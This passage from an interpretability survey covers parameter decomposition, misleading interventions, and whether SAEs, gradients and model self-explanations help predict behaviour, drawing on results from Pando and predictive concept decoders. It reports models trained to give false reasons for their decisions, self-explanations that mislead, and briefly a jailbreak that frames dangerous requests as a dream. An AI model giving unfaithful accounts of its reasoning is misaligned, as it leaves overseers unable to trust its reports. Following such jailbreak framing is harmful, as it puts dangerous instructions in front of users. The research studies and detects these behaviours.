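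| Importance | The sum of $\lvert g_c\rvert^p$, so that few subcomponents count as necessary | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many inputs | No | Yes |

The output has to stay the same when any combination of the unimportant parts is removed, because removing all of them together can hide their effects. Suppose one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing either one alone changes it by 5. VPD therefore has to treat both as important.

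The results are encouraging in toy models with known mechanisms. The first method recovered the mechanisms of three such models: one with superposition, one that computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and one that spreads its representations over several layers. However, it worked only within a narrow range of settings. SPD recovered the mechanisms of all three models, and of two harder variants on which the first method failed.

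VPD has since decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of 38,912 available subcomponents, about 10,000 stayed in use, and an average of 205 were active at each token. The original model's loss was 2.71. The decomposed model's loss was 2.84 when subcomponents were randomly removed, a level the original had reached after about 27% of its training compute. With only the subcomponents of nonzero importance, the loss was 2.94, which the original had reached after about 12%. The decomposition therefore does not preserve all of the model's ability.

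The decomposition also fails under a search for harmful removals. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that removing supposedly unimportant parts can drastically change the output.

Even a part that passes the removal test can have a misleading name. In some VPD runs, single subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the incoming activation pointed along $v_c$ or against it. This resembles the shared latents in Bal's toy network. Parameter decomposition is also limited by scale. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) puts its upper limit at about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude below the Gemma 2 models that have public SAEs.

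### Why a successful intervention can mislead

An intervention can put the model in a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that common interventions often move activations outside their natural range. Interchange can do this too, by combining values that never occur together, such as a strong "French" latent in a text with no French words. The paper proposes an extra training loss that keeps edited activations closer to natural ones.

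*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) distinguishes harmless departures, which are along directions that don't affect later layers, from pernicious ones, which produce the expected behaviour through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. In the example at the start, steering B is harmless and steering C is pernicious. If their dictionary vectors have the same length, both pushes move the activation equally far, so the two can't be distinguished by distance alone.

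Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error, making a real cause look unimportant. Suppose two latents both record that the text is in French, and later layers use whichever is larger. Ablating either one leaves the answer at "oui", so both would look unimportant if tested one at a time. Ablating both reveals their role, but with 100 active latents, a full search would have to cover 4,950 pairs, or about $10^{30}$ combinations of all sizes. Under VPD's removal rule, at least one of the two would have to count as important, but the other could still count as removable, and the list of important parts would then omit half of the mechanism.

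A latent that mixes concepts can also have a strong effect on the model's output. Suppose a dictionary vector is an equal mixture of the perpendicular directions for "French" and "recipe". Setting that latent to 4.2 adds as much of the French direction as setting A to 3, so the probability of "oui" again reaches 0.95. It also adds an equal amount of the recipe direction, which a test that measured only French would miss. RAVEL's isolation score measures side effects, but only on the facts that the experimenters chose to include.

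## Do the parts help anyone predict what the model will do?

An intervention shows what happens when an experimenter changes part of a model. Someone who oversees the model usually needs to know what the unchanged model will do on new inputs. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should be predictive as well as falsifiable and reproducible. A decomposition meets this standard only if its parts help people predict the model's behavior better than they could from its inputs and outputs alone.

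### Measuring the gain

In the test described in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a person or another model sees a question, the studied model's answer and a second question, and predicts the answer to the second question. The predictor then tries again with an explanation of the first answer. If accuracy is $A_0$ without the explanation and $A_1$ with it, the gain is $A_1-A_0$. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest gain possible:

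$$\text{normalised gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

An explanation that raises accuracy from 75% to 80% has a gain of 5 points. Its normalised gain is 20%, because it corrects a fifth of the errors. A negative gain means the explanation misled the predictor.

Automated interpretability scoring also involves prediction, but it tests how well a description predicts when a latent will be active rather than what the model will do. In the earlier "oui" example, the description "French text" would score perfectly for latent B, but it would not help anyone predict the model's answer, because a reader can already see which language the text is in.

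Decompositions should also be compared with simply asking the model to explain itself. Mayne and colleagues tested the explanations that 18 language models gave for their own answers to questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a second question, usually about a similar case that differed in one or two details. Seeing the self-explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 4–11 percentage points, a normalised gain of 11–37%. Self-explanations helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones, but 5–15% of the self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

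### Predicting a hidden rule

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a test in which asking the model does not always work. They fine-tuned 720 copies of a small Gemma 2 model to decide, by hidden rules, whether to buy a car, whether to choose a film, or whether a request violates a policy. Each input has ten named fields, and each rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of them. A two-field rule might be to buy a new car if it costs under $40,000 and a used one if it costs under $15,000.

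A third of the models learned to give only the decision. Another third learned to add the true reason, and the rest added a false reason that cited fields outside the rule. The predictor received ten random inputs with the model's decisions, plus one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 inferred a rule from these, and GPT-4.1 applied it to the other 90 inputs.

The tools worked as follows:

- Gradients measure how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each field. Relevance patching (RelP) is a modified version.
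- The SAE tool lists the latents most relevant to the decision, with their automatic descriptions.
- Circuit tracing maps chains of influence between the latents of transcoders.
- The logit lens converts intermediate activations into next-token scores, and token similarity compares them with the input tokens.

The table gives the percentage of held-out decisions predicted correctly, with 90% intervals of about ±2 points.

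| Added to the ten examples | Models that give no reason | Models that give true reasons | Models that give false reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's stated reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
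| Token similarity | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |

Asking the models worked best when they gave true reasons. In the other two groups, RelP was best, and only the gradient methods reliably beat the examples alone. For models that gave no reason, RelP's normalised gain was 19% and the SAE's was about zero. Four other ways of selecting SAE latents did no better. An AI agent that spent about 25 hours improving the predictor also tried SAE latents and discarded them. Its final version beat RelP by only one or two points.

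RelP was better at identifying the right fields than these accuracies suggest. For four-field rules, it raised the F1 score for naming the fields from 34% to 57%, but accuracy rose only from 57% to 61%. Such a rule has 15 branching points, and knowing which fields matter does not reveal the thresholds. An account of the mechanism can therefore be partly correct even if it improves accuracy only slightly.

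### Why the SAE latents did not help

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much any tool can help. Let $Y$ be the model's decision on a new input $X$, $D$ the examples, $V$ any reasons the model has stated, and $W$ the tool's output. For the best possible predictor,

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sqrt{\tfrac12\, I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)},$$

with the information in nats. A gain of 5 points thus requires at least 0.005 nats about each decision beyond what the predictor already has. A latent that only restates the input adds nothing. Real predictors can also do worse with a tool than without it, as may have happened with circuit tracing.

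To see what the tools were measuring, Zhong and colleagues scored each field from each tool's output. For the SAE, the score was the total activity of latents whose descriptions mentioned the field. Whether a field belonged to the rule explained 56% of the variance in RelP's scores, 19% in the gradient scores, and at most about 2% in the SAE variants' scores. SAE scores were no better than chance at separating fields in the rule from other fields.

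However, the SAEs were at a disadvantage because they came from Gemma Scope and were trained before these rules were introduced. An SAE trained on the fine-tuned models might have learned latents that tracked the decisions. The result also comes from artificial rules in one small model, so it is stronger evidence against using ready-made SAEs for this purpose than against decompositions in general.

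### Turning the explanation itself into a predictor

A language model can misread a good explanation or fill the gaps in a bad one. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, avoid both problems by turning each explanation into a formula. They studied models that make predictions from tables of data, using explanations that describe how each input feature affects the output. If $c_j$ is the effect curve for feature $j$, the formula simply adds up the effects:

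$$g(x)=c_0+\sum_j c_j(x_j).$$

Only the constant $c_0$ is fitted. The score is the share of variance in the model's output that $g$ captures on new inputs.

Selbæk and Hammer compared four standard methods on 13 real datasets. SHAP, which divides each prediction among the features, scored 0.80. Accumulated local effects and partial dependence, which both draw a curve of each feature's average effect, scored 0.71 and 0.70. LIME, which fits a simple model around each input, scored 0.54. As a control, they shuffled the values along each curve, so that the effects had the right sizes but belonged to the wrong feature values. All four scores fell below zero, which is worse than always predicting the average.

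Adding up the separate effects of inputs cannot capture interactions between them. Suppose a model outputs $x_1+x_1x_2$, where each input is independently 1 or −1 with equal probability. The effect curve for $x_1$ accounts for half of the variance, and no sum of separate curves can recover the rest. An explanation that describes latents one at a time has the same limitation if the latents interact in later layers.

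The formula also has to use the parts individually, because otherwise its accuracy is not evidence about them. SHAP's contributions to a prediction always add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Selbæk and Hammer show that a predictor using only these totals would give the same answers if the individual contributions were made up, as long as the totals stayed the same. Substitution tests of SAEs have the same weakness, since they use only the reconstruction and not the individual latents.

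### Training a decomposition to predict behaviour

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) made prediction the training objective. Its encoder reads activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B and keeps the 16 most active of 32,768 latents for each token. A decoder, a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama, receives those latents and a question about the model. The encoder never sees the question, so its latents have to be useful for many questions.

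Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on web text. The encoder read Llama's activations on a 16-token passage, and the decoder had to predict the next 16 tokens. Because the target was the actual text, training rewarded the encoder for passing on information about the text even if Llama didn't use it. The researchers also tried using Llama's own predictions as the target, which worked slightly worse. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama assumed about a user, such as the user's job.

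The researchers had left assumptions about age and gender out of this training, but the decoder eventually did about as well on them as one that could read the full activations. When they replaced the encoder with their best SAE and trained only the decoder, the decoder did poorly. This is fairly direct evidence that a dictionary trained for reconstruction can be a poor basis for predicting behaviour, at least for this decoder.

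The results were less favourable for human readers. On automated interpretability, the SAE overtook the new method as the training data grew, though it needed 50 active latents per token to do so. When Huang and colleagues added a known concept to Llama's activations, the SAE's most relevant latents also had more fitting descriptions than the new method's. In one example, Llama assumed that a user was male, and the relevant latents had descriptions such as "the name 'Luis' in various contexts". The decoder receives vectors rather than these descriptions, so its success does not show that a person could make the same prediction.

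The decoder could sometimes predict what the model was about to do. One set of prompts tricked Llama into giving dangerous instructions by presenting them as part of a dream. The decoder named the dangerous action 50% of the time using only activations from the prompt, while every other method did so less than 30% of the time. For another trick, the decoder's success rate more than tripled when it read the full activations instead of the 16 latents, so the latents had left out important information.

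Selbæk and Hammer warn that using a trained decoder makes such results harder to interpret. A more capable decoder can extract more from the same explanation, so accuracy depends on the decoder's ability as well as on the latents.

### Proofs that use the mechanism

A proof checker cannot use general knowledge to guess what a model will do. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) therefore used proofs to test their understanding of 151 small transformers. The transformers had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They attend more to larger numbers and copy whatever they attend to.

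Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs proves its exact accuracy but takes a lot of computation. A proof based on the mechanism can skip most inputs, as long as it allows for the worst case in everything the mechanism leaves unexplained. The table shows how much computation each kind of proof takes and the accuracy it guarantees. "Unexplained dimensions" is the number of values still needed to describe the network's behaviour fully.

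| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% | $2^{30}$ |
| Split the network into three paths and check each | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% | $2^{14}$ |
| Use the whole mechanism | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% | $2^{13}$ |
| The same, with cruder bounds on the errors | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% | $2^{13}$ |

Splitting the network into paths cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. Using the whole mechanism cuts the computation by another factor of 16 but lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats the tightness of the guarantee as a measure of the explanation's accuracy and the computation needed for the proof as a measure of its simplicity, so a good explanation improves the tradeoff between them. For proofs of similar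 length, Gross and colleagues found tighter guarantees in networks that fitted the simplified mechanism more closely. A wrong account of the mechanism can weaken the guarantee but cannot make it false.

The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If ten unexplained terms are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum is typically about 3 in size, but a proof has to allow for a size of 10. Over many components, this gap can leave almost no guarantee even when the actual errors are harmless, which makes the method hard to extend to language models.

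Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case bounds with estimates of what typically happens. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) does this for multi-layer perceptrons with random weights. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of inputs and approximates the means, correlations and higher-order statistics of each layer in turn. For the same amount of computation, it estimated the average output with less error than sampling did, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. These networks are untrained, and the algorithm uses no named concepts, so predicting a network's average behaviour does not always require finding concepts in it.

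### A short description for a particular reader

We can express an improvement in prediction as compression. If a reader gives the model's actual answer a probability $q$, recording that answer for the reader takes $-\log_2 q$ bits. An explanation that raises $q$ from 0.75 to 0.95 saves about 0.34 bits per answer, so the savings match the length of a 1,000-bit explanation after about 2,900 answers. MDL-SAEs, by contrast, minimise the bits needed to describe activations, which could include many details that never affect an answer.

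The saving depends on what the reader already knows. *Pando* included a program that used the fact that the rules were decision trees but had no access to the model's internals. It searched for trees that fitted the ten examples and made predictions by a vote among them. It was 2–3.5 points more accurate than the language-model predictor with the same examples, roughly the advantage that gradients gave. The two predictors differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that knowing the form of the rule helped about as much as some access to the model's internals.

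*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes models trained to explain their own unusual behaviour. The explanations helped weaker readers predict what the models would do but made stronger readers less accurate, apparently because they were specific and confident but often wrong. A gain measured with one reader may therefore not hold for users who know much more or less.

### When the predictor ignores the explanation

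Tests with human readers are expensive. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used both people and language models as predictors, and notes that writing test questions by hand is also expensive. Using a language model as the reader is cheaper, but the model may already be able to do the task.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found signs of this problem. They had language models predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers a person's profession from a biography. The classifiers were right on half of the test texts and wrong on the other half, so a predictor that always gave the true label would score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, predictors scored above 70% on several datasets, which means they guessed many of the classifiers' mistakes.

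Explanations based on SAE latents gave small gains with three of the four predictors. In one test, the SAE explanation for the class "dentist" used words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". The explanation from a standard statistical decomposition listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both explanations led to an average score of 71.2%. The predictors may have used the explanations a little, but they seem to have relied mostly on prior knowledge.

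Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" prevents this kind of guessing, but an explanation can then score well just by revealing the names. Poché and colleagues tested an "explanation" that gave only the real name of each class. It beat every genuine method, although it contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including this baseline and testing on more of the classifier's errors.

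### Which inputs, and which mechanism?

The size of the gain depends heavily on the test inputs. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, because the predictors could not simply guess the answer. In *Pando*, RelP's advantage for models that gave no reasons fell from about 10 points with three examples to less than 5 with ten. The inputs can also change which method works better. Selbæk and Hammer found that SHAP beat partial dependence by 0.096 on real data but was slightly worse on synthetic data with independent features.

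Mayne and colleagues warn against test questions too different from the original question. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. Asking it whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill mainly tests whether the predictor knows what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. A closer question can expose a bad explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let four men die instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it avoided active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved despite that explanation.

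An explanation may predict a model's output accurately but describe the wrong mechanism. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose the masculine article in Spanish. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, "this neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" predict the model's output equally well. Only the first would mean that the model infers gender from profession. To tell them apart, a researcher needs inputs for which the two explanations predict different outputs, such as a sentence about a male nurse.

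Interventions can provide further evidence. When Huang and colleagues asked their decoder about Llama's refusals of harmful requests, it cited legal liability about half the time, and a latent for legal contexts was among the most active in 48 of 50 cases. This is evidence that the activations contained legal information, but they did not directly test whether that information caused the refusals. The decoder also linked Llama's error of mistakenly ranking 9.11 above 9.9 to dates. Earlier researchers had found that this error disappeared when they suppressed neurons related to dates.
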